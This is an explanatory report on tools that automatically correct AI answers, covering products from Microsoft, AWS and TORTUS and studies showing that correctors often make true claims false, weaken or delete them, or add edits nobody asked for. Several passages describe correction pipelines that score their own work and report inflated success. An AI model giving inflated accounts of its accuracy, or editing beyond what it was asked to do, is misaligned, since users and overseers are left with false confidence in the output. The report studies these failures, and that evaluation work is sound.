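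Microsoft's manual still labelled the correction feature a preview in 2026. The checker accepts text in other languages, but Microsoft has optimised it only for English, so quality may be lower elsewhere. The Chinese translation of the guide limits the answer to 7,500 characters and requires customers to connect their own copy of GPT-4 Turbo, in the November 2023 version. The translation may be out of date, but if the requirement still applies, a three-year-old model could be editing the output of a much newer one. Each correction also adds time and cost.

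Two outside experts cited in Euronews' *Microsoft claims new AI correction feature can fix hallucinations* were cautious about the feature when it appeared. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, said it would probably reduce hallucinations but couldn't eliminate them. He added that Microsoft hadn't given a figure for the reduction, because proving one would take a huge collection of known hallucinations. Jesse Kommandeur, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, read a Microsoft paper about the method and said it looked promising but probably had limitations.

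The Decoder reported that, according to initial data, only 0.1% to 1% of the targeted inconsistencies remained after correction in the best cases. This figure covers only the kinds of mismatch that the tool looks for, and it leaves out any errors that the rewriting added.

Vectara, which makes the HHEM checker, also offers a corrector. It has released HCMBench, a toolkit for testing correction models that lets outsiders check a vendor's figures on their own data.

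### Testing an answer against written rules

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a tool called Automated Reasoning checks for questions that have fixed rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The operator first turns a written policy into logical rules. The software then translates each exchange into logic and tests it against those rules.

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* uses the example of an employee who has worked full-time for two years and asks about parental leave. The assistant answers that she is eligible. The software translates the exchange into two premises and a claim:

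- Premises: she works full-time, and she has 24 months of service.
- Claim: she is eligible for parental leave.

Suppose the company's rule is that employees can take parental leave if and only if they work full-time and have at least 12 months of service. The rule and the premises together prove the claim, so the finding is "valid". If the assistant had said she wasn't eligible, the finding would be "invalid". The table lists all seven findings with examples based on this rule.

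| Finding | What it means | Example | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The premises and rules prove the claim | A full-time employee with two years' service is eligible | Show the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | The same employee is not eligible | Rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true in some cases and false in others | An employee with two years' service is eligible, with no mention of her hours | Add the missing condition, or ask the user |
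| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict themselves | An employee works both full-time and part-time in the same job | Ask the user, then review the rules if the problem persists |
| Translation ambiguous | The text has several possible translations | An employee has worked there "on and off" for two years | Ask the user |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the software's limits | A long answer combines dozens of conditions | Split the text, or say that the answer is unverified |
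| No translations | Nothing in the text relates to the rules | The canteen opens at noon | Show the answer without this check, or use another filter |

A rewriter needs to change the conclusion of an "invalid" answer, but may only need to add a condition to a "satisfiable" one, such as "if you work full-time". For a satisfiable finding, the software gives one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and the second shows which condition is missing.

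The software only reports its findings, so the customer's application has to act on them. AWS recommends a loop for answers that need rewriting. The application gives a language model the original answer, the premises and claims, the rules that the answer broke, and an instruction to make the answer consistent with those rules. AWS also advises including the source documents or the policy rules. The software then checks the new answer, and the loop continues until it finds the answer valid or the application reaches a limit, typically two to five rounds.

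AWS's guide gives two different recommendations for an answer that still fails at that point. The recommendation in its table of findings is to block an invalid answer and show a fallback message. In its diagram of the loop, the last step is to return the best version with a warning. Blocking the answer is safer for a question about legal or medical rights.

A valid finding proves only the part of the answer that the software translated. Suppose the assistant adds that the personnel office will approve the leave within a day. If the rules don't cover approval times, the software lists this statement as untranslated and doesn't check it. The eligibility claim can still receive a valid finding, and an application that uses only the finding will show the whole answer.

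The proof also depends on its premises. If the employee has miscounted her months of service, the software can prove that she is eligible when she isn't. An error in the written rules has the same effect for every employee who asks. Language models do the translation into logic, and they can also introduce errors by misreading a sentence. The software will then produce a valid proof of the wrong claim.

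A configuration mistake can switch off the reasoning check. With two of the three ways to connect the software, developers have to put special tags around the text they want checked. If they leave the tags out, the request still succeeds without an error, but the check doesn't run. Other parts of the guardrail, such as the harmful-content filter, still work, so the system can appear to be fully protected. The only sign is a usage counter that reads 0, and AWS tells developers to confirm that it is above 0.

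Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for these checks. That is a best-case figure for how often the software judges answers correctly. It doesn't measure how many rewritten answers are true, and it can't cover statements the software never translated or text it never received.

### Who judges the rewrite?

In most of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, the same language model found the errors, rewrote the answer and scored the result. If the model misreads a passage, it can flag a true claim, replace it with a false one and then count the replacement as an improvement. Li and Flanigan's scores for biographies are somewhat more independent because a separate model compares the text with Wikipedia, but they still depend on a language model's judgment.

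FactCorrector has a further advantage when its own checker scores the results. It accepts a rewrite only if the checker's score rises, so scoring the answer again with the same checker is unlikely to show a fall. This may partly explain why its average score never fell on the history answers, while the other methods' scores usually did. The paper states that all the other methods made those answers worse, but its results show gains for RAC with two of the four models.

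Precision scores also give little information about damage to correct claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this separately on 100 true claims, each paired with both supporting and contradicting passages. An ideal corrector would leave every claim unchanged. A different model, from DeepSeek, judged whether each corrected claim kept its original meaning.

The table compares the results of that test with those on VELI5. Both columns are averages over the same three language models. Precision on VELI5 was 74% before correction.

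| Method | Precision on VELI5 after correction | True claims left with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 94% | 75% |
| Prompt using the model's own knowledge | 93% | 21% |
| Prompt using search results for the question | 91% | 10% |
| RAC | 88% | 79% |
| CRITIC | 88% | 31% |

On VELI5, FactCorrector and the simplest prompt had almost equal precision, but FactCorrector preserved the meaning of true claims more than three times as often. RAC preserved it slightly more often than FactCorrector, although it tied for last on precision. A developer who chose a corrector by precision alone could easily pick one that rewrites nearly everything.

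The second column probably overstates the damage in ordinary use. The researchers chose claims with conflicting evidence, which makes mistakes more likely. A changed claim may still be true, for example if the rewriter expanded a short sentence into a paragraph. But even the two most careful methods altered the meaning of more than a fifth of the claims, none of which needed correction.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also asked people to review 30 of the corrections in VELI5. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims and failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. In an average answer, it therefore repaired about 1.6 wrong claims and lost about 1.2 correct ones. Some of the lost claims may have been deleted, which is less harmful than making them false. An answer that has lost half of its true claims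 can still score 100% on factual precision if evidence supports everything that is left.

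## How can a correction make a true statement false?

Human reviewers of FactCorrector's corrections found that more than a quarter of the correct claims had been lost. Such losses have several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. The table shows six ways a correction can make true text false. The second example comes from a medical recording, and the others are invented examples about the town hall's assistant.

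| What goes wrong | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The checker flags a true claim | You have two weeks to appeal. | You have 28 days to appeal. |
| The corrector lacks the evidence | loss of hair | loss of hearing |
| The source is out of date | An appeal now costs £12. | An appeal now costs £10. |
| The rewriter makes an unnecessary edit | You may appeal in person. | You must appeal in person. |
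| The rewriter deletes a qualification | We refund the fee if you win. | We refund the fee. |
| The rewriter fixes one claim but not the next | Go to the Station Road office. It is open until 8 p.m. | Go to the Mill Street office. It is open until 8 p.m. |

The causes can overlap. An out-of-date source, for example, often does its damage by triggering a false alarm.

### A false alarm

A rewriter's instructions are usually to correct the flagged claim, not to decide whether it needs correcting. In the first example, the parking rules give residents 14 days to appeal, but the checker fails to match "14 days" with "two weeks". The rewriter then looks for a different deadline in the rules and finds the 28 days that residents have to pay the fine. A second check might not catch the mistake, because the new figure appears in the source.

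When a checker wrongly refutes a true claim, a rewriter may make it false instead of comparing it with the rules and leaving it alone. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found 15 correct claims that a rewriter turned into errors after a checker refuted them.

The risk of making a true statement false is greatest when most flags are wrong. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial Chinese proofreading products on professional texts with planted factual errors. Only 4% to 7% of the products' edits matched the needed correction. The test accepts only one correct version of each edit, so it probably understates the products' accuracy. A writer using these products can reject a bad suggestion, but an automatic filter would apply it.

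### A corrector without the evidence

Checking an answer again doesn't help much if the corrector has nothing new to check it against. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of correction methods, the value of a revision depends on what information the second attempt has that the first lacked. Without new information, a corrector can only replace unlikely text with likelier text, so it can replace a true but unlikely statement with a false one.

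Speech transcription is a good way to study this because the evidence is a recording, which researchers can withhold from the corrector. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts, once with the audio and once without. Gemini also corrected transcripts from a conventional speech recogniser, again with and without the audio. As a control, it transcribed each recording a second time without seeing any earlier transcript.

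The researchers used computer-generated Russian speech on scientific topics, Russian audiobooks and English medical dictation. The table shows how often a correction added at least one error to a transcript that had none.

| Recordings | Own draft, no audio | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's transcript, no audio | Recogniser's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
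| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Without the audio, Gemini changed the correct words "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Both phrases are plausible in a medical note, so Gemini couldn't tell from the text alone which one the speaker said. In another case, the speech recogniser had written "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug. Gemini corrected the name when it had the audio, but without the audio it changed the word to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller.

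Gemini could sometimes correct an error using only its general knowledge. It changed "forxa" to the drug name Forxiga without the audio, but left the mistake in place when it was given the recording.

The usual measure of transcription quality, the word error rate, hides much of this damage. It counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words that the speaker said. A correction changes it as follows:

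improvement = (words repaired − words damaged + added words removed) ÷ words spoken

When Gemini corrected its own drafts of the medical dictation, the audio reduced the damage by 1.72 words per 100. But Gemini also repaired 0.74 fewer words per 100 and left in 1.08 more added words, so the overall error rate hardly changed. Many of the added words were only spelling differences, such as "post operative" for "postoperative", so the overall error rate is a poor guide to how often the meaning was wrong.

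The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the audio, because the instructions also differed. With the audio, Gemini had to transcribe the recording and use the existing text as a hint or guide. Without it, Gemini had to correct only likely mistakes and, for its own drafts, leave anything uncertain unchanged. These stricter instructions should have reduced the damage, yet the damage was greater without the audio. For repairs, the difference in instructions favours the audio, because without it the instructions for the recogniser's transcripts ruled out some useful edits.

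The percentages in the table also call for caution because they include changes that affect only spelling, and those for natural speech come from few error-free transcripts. When Gemini had the audio, it may have transcribed the recording again without using its draft.

A second model, Voxtral-Small-24B, did not show the same pattern. It rarely edited its own drafts without the audio, so there was less damage for the audio to prevent. Adding the audio reduced damage on the medical dictation but mostly increased it on the Russian recordings. A third model, GPT Audio, introduced errors into 21% and 31% of the correct transcripts in two of the collections even though it had the audio. Withholding the audio seems most harmful when a model edits freely, but some models still damage correct transcripts when they have it.

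Written sources can help in the same way as a recording. Kai and colleagues tested two large Chinese models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5, with and without search results. Without search results, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, and 24% of GLM-4.7's factual edits and 18% of Kimi-K2.5's matched the reference correction. With search results, the shares rose to 53% for GLM-4.7 and 56% for Kimi-K2.5.

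### An out-of-date source or checker

A corrector with evidence can still introduce an error if the evidence is out of date. It will then replace a true statement with an outdated claim from the document, as with Microsoft's SuperWidget.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade-old doctrine requiring judges to defer to federal agencies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and asked them again with an outdated document.

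Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. With an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the models' error rates rose to 66% and 75%. Correction prompts often contain a similar instruction because they are meant to make an answer agree with its source.

Stronger models can make the same mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but one outdated document led it to abandon 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The models in the main comparison followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, but they couldn't reliably tell which documents still applied.

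Adding dates did little to solve this. Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The models often gave similar answers for dates before and after the rule changed. But when the prompt specified when the old rule stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A document's publication date is easy to store, but someone has to find out and record when its advice expired.

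These models were answering questions rather than correcting finished answers, so the percentages may not apply to a filter. But an earlier benchmark, *HoH* (2025), also found that outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant information.

The checker's training data can also be out of date. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation. A filter that made the same mistake could delete a correct news report or reverse its meaning.

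Wired blamed the models' training cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When CJR's research partner, the Tow Center, asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The old training data mattered only because ChatGPT hadn't searched the first time.

Some checkers reject new facts even when they have the right evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models true claims about events after the models' training data ended (*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*). They used only claims that the models had judged wrongly without evidence, so the results don't show how often a checker would reject ordinary news. Given correct evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash still judged 73.6% of the claims false, while Llama3-8B, a much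 smaller model, judged 2.7% false.

Llama3-8B was also easier to mislead with false evidence, abandoning about 69% of its correct verdicts in a separate test, compared with about 45% for Gemini. A checker that readily accepts its documents therefore handles recent events well if the documents are current, but makes more mistakes if they are wrong.

In *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (2026), Churchill describes how an AI agent that sorts news for his company flagged a real Anthropic announcement as a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser sounded invented. Opening the announcement on Anthropic's website was enough to show that it was real. By contrast, an AI agent in one of the tests by Kai and colleagues searched again when its results disagreed on whether a government figure was 136 or 123. It identified the source for 123 as outdated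 and kept 136, the correct figure.

### Unnecessary edits

A rewriter may change text that contains no error and has not been flagged by any checker. Kai and colleagues measured this by giving models error-free Chinese paragraphs from professional writing and telling them to fix only clear errors and preserve the meaning. A perfect proofreader would have made no edits. The table shows the number of edits per 100 characters.

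| Model | No search | Language check, then fact check with search | One combined check with search | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Paragraphs in the study average about 466 characters. At the highest rate in the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 would make about five edits to a paragraph of that length. The models often justified such changes by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard".

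Search results made factual corrections more accurate, but with them these three models also made more edits to error-free text. The AI agents did better, especially with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. An agent first lists the specific problems to check, which may make it less likely to rewrite sentences just for style.

Kai and colleagues argue that two rounds of correction make the problem worse, because the second round starts with cleaner text and makes more stylistic changes. Their results on error-free text support this only in part, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B made about as many edits in one combined check as in two separate ones.

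The study counts edits, not changes in meaning. Many of the edits may have replaced one suitable word with another. But a small change in wording can change a rule, as when "may" becomes "must". Other edits add content. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a simple prompt to ask language models to correct speech transcripts. One transcript ended with the words "by saying", and the model completed the sentence with a quotation that wasn't in the transcript.

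Damage can build up when a model edits the same text repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same content as the original.

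The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The program for recipes ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg, but deducts points for a change to 800 g. The table shows how closely the documents matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
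| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Over 20 edits, the three strongest models lost an average of about 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better. GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o.

About 80% of the loss came from occasional large failures, in which a pair of edits lowered a document's score by at least 10 points at once, rather than from a steady build-up of small ones. A few good results are therefore weak evidence that an editing model is safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. An altered figure may be harder to notice than a missing one, because the document still looks complete.

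Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. A model could use these to change only the relevant lines, but all four did worse with the tools than without them.

A filter that edits a short chatbot answer should do less damage than this. Its edits are usually simpler than splitting and merging files, and Laban and colleagues found that such local edits cause fewer errors. Shorter documents also degrade less. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. But some filters edit an answer several times. AWS, for example, suggests up to five rounds of rewriting, and each round adds another chance of a large failure.

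### A weakened or deleted claim

A system that rewrites a claim until it passes the checker can succeed by making the claim vague. Suppose a medical assistant correctly writes that a drug lowers the risk of stroke by 20%, but the grounding document doesn't mention strokes. The rewriter might change this to "The drug may affect the risk of stroke." The new sentence is hard to refute, but the patient no longer learns how much the drug helps, or even that it helps. The cardiology audit found 11 medically defensible claims that the system had weakened because its documents didn't support them.

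Other systems delete unsupported claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a method that removes every claim with a support score below a set threshold. One of the deleted claims was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The software treated the arrest and the possible punishment as one claim, so it would have deleted both even if only the date was wrong.

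Splitting a text into smaller claims avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose an answer reads, "Adults can take this painkiller. People with kidney disease should not." If the grounding document supports the first sentence but doesn't mention kidney disease, the filter may delete the second. The remaining sentence is then false for adults with kidney disease and could harm them.

### One corrected claim, several dependent ones

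The last example in the opening table shows how a correct edit can make another sentence false. The assistant sent the resident to the wrong office, Station Road, but gave the right closing time for that office. The rewriter correctly changed the office to Mill Street, which closes at 5 p.m. "It" in the next sentence now refers to Mill Street, so the closing time given there is false, although the rewriter didn't change that sentence.

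More often, the later claims were false from the start because they built on the first mistake. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether fixing the first mistake would fix the later ones. They gave three language models 200 difficult factual questions and selected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and had the model continue from there.

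The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1% when the researchers inserted the correct fact, but inserting a different wrong fact into the same answers worked about as well. Among the 97 answers that a model continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The drop therefore doesn't show that later errors became less common because the inserted fact was correct.

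The models seem to have lacked the knowledge to continue correctly. When Sadi and colleagues asked the same questions again without the earlier answers, the models got only 2 of 111 right. Any replacement might have helped by interrupting the original chain of false details. The new text wasn't much shorter, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement.

In this experiment, the models rewrote everything after the inserted fact. A filter that replaced only the wrong fact would have left all the later errors. Rewriting the rest removed many of them, but about half of the answers still contained at least one. The questions were deliberately obscure, the models had no documents to consult, and 72 of the 111 answers came from one small model. A stronger model with a good source might continue more accurately.

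A correction can also remove a sign that something else is wrong. Kai and colleagues describe a medical text with a misspelled diagnosis of urethritis, although the symptoms point to vaginitis. Models often corrected the spelling and left the wrong diagnosis. Fang and colleagues report a similar case in which a model changed the meaningless "hask capacity" in a transcript to "task capacity", which was also wrong. A reader might have questioned "hask", but "task" is easier to overlook because it is a real word.

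## How often did corrections add errors in a claim-by-claim medical audit?

In November 2026 Ilkin Masimov, Rufana Baghirli and Muhammad Rashid published an audit of a system that corrects AI answers about heart disease. They examined all 606 claims that the system's checker flagged on its first pass, many of them repeats. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the distinct flagged claims included 59 false ones, of which the system repaired 38, and 75 true ones, of which it turned 15 into errors. The paper also concludes that the system cut hallucinations roughly tenfold, but its own data suggest a much smaller reduction.

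### How the system worked

The researchers wrote 160 questions about four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology published between 2021 and 2025. Of the questions, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts, such as the threshold for a diagnosis. Baghirli, an internal medicine doctor, approved all 160.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims, compared each claim with five guideline passages, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new version. The system allowed up to three rounds of correction.

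The rewriting prompt listed each refuted claim with the checker's reason in one short sentence. The paper doesn't mention any guideline passages in this prompt, so GPT-5.4 apparently had to correct each claim using only that reason and what it had learned in training.

The researchers tried four ways of finding passages. The first kept each guideline table whole. The second split many tables into single recommendations or rows. The third also limited the search to the right guideline, and the fourth limited it further to the right section. With three runs of each, the experiment produced 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 final answers, each costing less than two cents.

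### About half of the flags were wrong

The table shows how the researchers classified the flagged claims. The same claim could appear in several runs and set-ups, so there are many more flags than distinct claims.

| Audit result | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
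| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Only 47% of the flags were real hallucinations, so counting every flag as one would have given about twice the actual number. The next table compares the four search methods.

| Search method | Flags | Precision | Distinct hallucinations caught in three runs (of 59) |
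|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Split tables | 154 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Split tables, right guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Split tables, right guideline and section | 154 | 50.6% | 47 |

The differences in precision are small enough to be due to chance. The last method also had an advantage that a live assistant might lack, because the researchers knew which section each question came from.

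Most of the 59 real hallucinations were close to correct. Twenty-five had a wrong number, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

The precision figures depend on the researchers' labels, and Baghirli's clinical check covered only some of them. She reviewed the 62 distinct claims that looked like real hallucinations and moved three to another category. The paper doesn't describe a similar review of the claims labelled as checker errors. A second checker also flagged 113 of those 235 claims. Even if all 113 were real hallucinations, precision would rise only to 66%.

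A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 hallucinations, depending on the search method. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues conclude that a single run misses most hallucinations, but each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some of the "missed" errors may not have been in that run's answer. On the other hand, the 59 exclude any hallucinations that the checker never flagged.

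### What correction did to the flagged claims

The table shows what became of the real hallucinations and of the true claims that the checker wrongly flagged. It counts distinct claims.

| Outcome | Real hallucinations (59) | Wrongly flagged true claims (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
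| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 64% of the real hallucinations. Of the true claims that the checker wrongly flagged, it made 20% false and weakened another 23%. The share of all true claims made false must be far lower than 20%, because the checker never flagged most of them.

After the last round, the 1,920 final answers still contained 76 flagged claims. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were wrong. The 49 errors had four origins:

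- 26 were original hallucinations that correction had failed to fix.
- 17 were errors that correction had introduced.
- 3 followed a different version of the guideline.
- 3 were new errors.

The paper finds that correction caused 17 of the 49 genuine errors in final answers, or 35%. But the 49 include only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end, so they leave out any false rewrite that passed the check. Elsewhere the paper mentions 44 instances of harm from correction, without explaining how they relate to the 17. Many of the other instances may be false rewrites that passed the check, in which case correction caused more errors than the 35% implies.

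### The second checker and the blind review

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions and passages and had it check all 606 flagged claims and a sample of 300 that the first checker had marked supported. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations and disputed 11 of the 300 supported claims.

The two checkers agreed on 74.2% of these decisions. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

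κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.742 − 0.478) ÷ (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.51

This level of agreement is usually called moderate. If the system had corrected only the claims that both checkers refuted, 61% of its flags would have been real hallucinations instead of 47%, but it would have left 50 of the 284 uncorrected. The second checker would not have flagged about 20 of the 44 claims that correction harmed. However, GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when judging them.

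To look for errors that the first checker had missed, Baghirli reviewed 100 of the supported claims without seeing either model's verdict. She found errors in 2 of the 89 claims drawn at random from those that both checkers accepted, and in 3 of the 11 that the second checker disputed. Disputed claims were rare, so the estimate has to weight the two groups by their share of the 300:

miss rate = (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) ≈ 3.2%

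All five errors were small deviations, not inventions. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. But the system accepted 14,274 claims, so a 3.2% error rate implies about 452 wrong ones. With only five errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be between 95 and 963. The estimate also rests on the judgement of one doctor, who co-wrote the paper.

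### How much did the errors really fall?

The paper reports that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error. According to its methods section, this figure counts claims still refuted in the final answers. An answer with a wrong claim that the checker accepted therefore counts as free of errors. If the 452 estimated errors were all in different answers, they would affect 24% of the answers. The real share is likely lower because some answers probably contain several errors, but 1.7% is only a minimum.

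The claimed tenfold reduction also mixes units. It compares 284 false claims before correction with 32 faulty answers afterwards, and one answer can contain several false claims. The table repeats the comparison with the same unit before and after. Its last row adds the estimated 452 errors that the checker accepted.

| What is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's comparison: flagged false claims, then answers | 284 | 32 | 89% |
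| Flagged false claims, before and after | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| All false claims, flagged or accepted (estimate) | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The last row assumes that rewriting an answer neither fixed nor added errors in the claims the checker had accepted. Given the uncertainty in the blind review, the reduction could be from 19% to 62%. The estimate also leaves out false rewrites that the checker accepted, and any errors in claims it marked unverifiable, which nobody reviewed.

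On these figures, about 5% of the checked claims were false at the start. The system made the answers more accurate overall, but the checker had never flagged most of the errors that remained, so better rewriting couldn't have fixed them. Masimov and colleagues also conclude that the checker limits the system's accuracy, though they emphasize its false alarms more than its misses.

### The oncology study it builds on

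The cardiology system's design comes from *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a study of cancer questions by Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026). They used an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for every step. GPT-4o had guideline passages when it wrote its answers, unlike GPT-5.4 in the cardiology study. The system then searched again for passages about each claim.

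Medical experts judged the results on 215 questions. The tumour-board questions came from real patients whose treatment a group of hospital specialists had discussed.

| Questions | Precision | Recall | Wrongly flagged claims made false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer | 66% | 78% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 47% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
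| 40 tumour-board cases | 85% | 46% | 17% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 86% | 52% | 0% | 7.7% | 3% |

In total, about 41 answers improved and 9 got worse. Correction helped most with the tumour-board cases, where no guideline passage contained a ready-made answer. As in the cardiology study, the checker missed many errors. Its recall was close to 50% in three of the four sets. The researchers had used the other set, on prostate cancer, to choose their instructions.

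The zeros in the fourth column are weak evidence that correction is safe. The second set had a precision of 100%, so it had no wrongly flagged claims for correction to damage. The percentages for the tumour-board cases are consistent with six wrongly flagged claims, one of which became false. Similar estimates for the other sets bring the total to about 21 wrongly flagged claims, with still only one made false. That is a lower share than the 15 of 75 in the cardiology study, perhaps because the oncology system's rewriter had better access to evidence, but one case is too few to be sure.

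The published figures also differ from the preprint by Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. The preprint reported 97% precision on the tumour-board cases and said that correction made none of the wrongly flagged claims false. With so few wrongly flagged claims, changing a handful of labels can change the result substantially.

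On the prostate cancer set, Vladika and colleagues also tested six models that anyone can download. Llama 3 70B made half of the claims it wrongly flagged false when it corrected them. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, did the same to 44% of its wrongly flagged claims, but it improved 30% of the answers and worsened only 6%. Its checker found 83% of the errors and raised few false alarms, so it had many errors to fix and few true claims to damage. OpenBioLLM, another medical model, made none of its wrongly flagged claims false, but it worsened 10% of the answers and improved only 4%. A system can therefore make answers worse even when it keeps wrongly flagged claims true, for instance when it fits the corrected claims back into the answer.

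Claim-by-claim checking wasn't always better than having the model criticise and revise its own answer. On an automatically scored test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, the full claim-by-claim system raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points, while self-revision raised it by 2.9. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the full system added 4.4 points and self-revision added 0.8. The full system used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer did.

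### Automatic correction of clinical notes

Some clinicians use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note for the patient's record. The transcript is the main grounding document. In *Hardening The Shell*, the company TORTUS describes The Shell, a filter for its own scribe. The filter looks for passages that the consultation doesn't support, deletes or rewrites them, and checks each rewrite before using it.

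TORTUS tested The Shell in the background on more than 150,000 consultations, while clinicians still received the uncorrected notes. The company reports that The Shell removed 92.7% of 193,410 detected hallucinations, and removed all of them from 81% of the affected notes. The share of all notes with no detected hallucinations rose from about a third to 86%.

As with FactCorrector, the same checks find the faults, approve the corrections and apparently score the result, so the 92.7% doesn't measure how often the notes became accurate. In the cardiology study, a similar measure found no flagged claims in 96.2% to 98.8% of the final answers, although the blind review suggests that many contained errors. TORTUS doesn't report a human audit of the corrected notes. It promises that no unsupported content reaches the final note, but by its own count about 14% of notes still had some.

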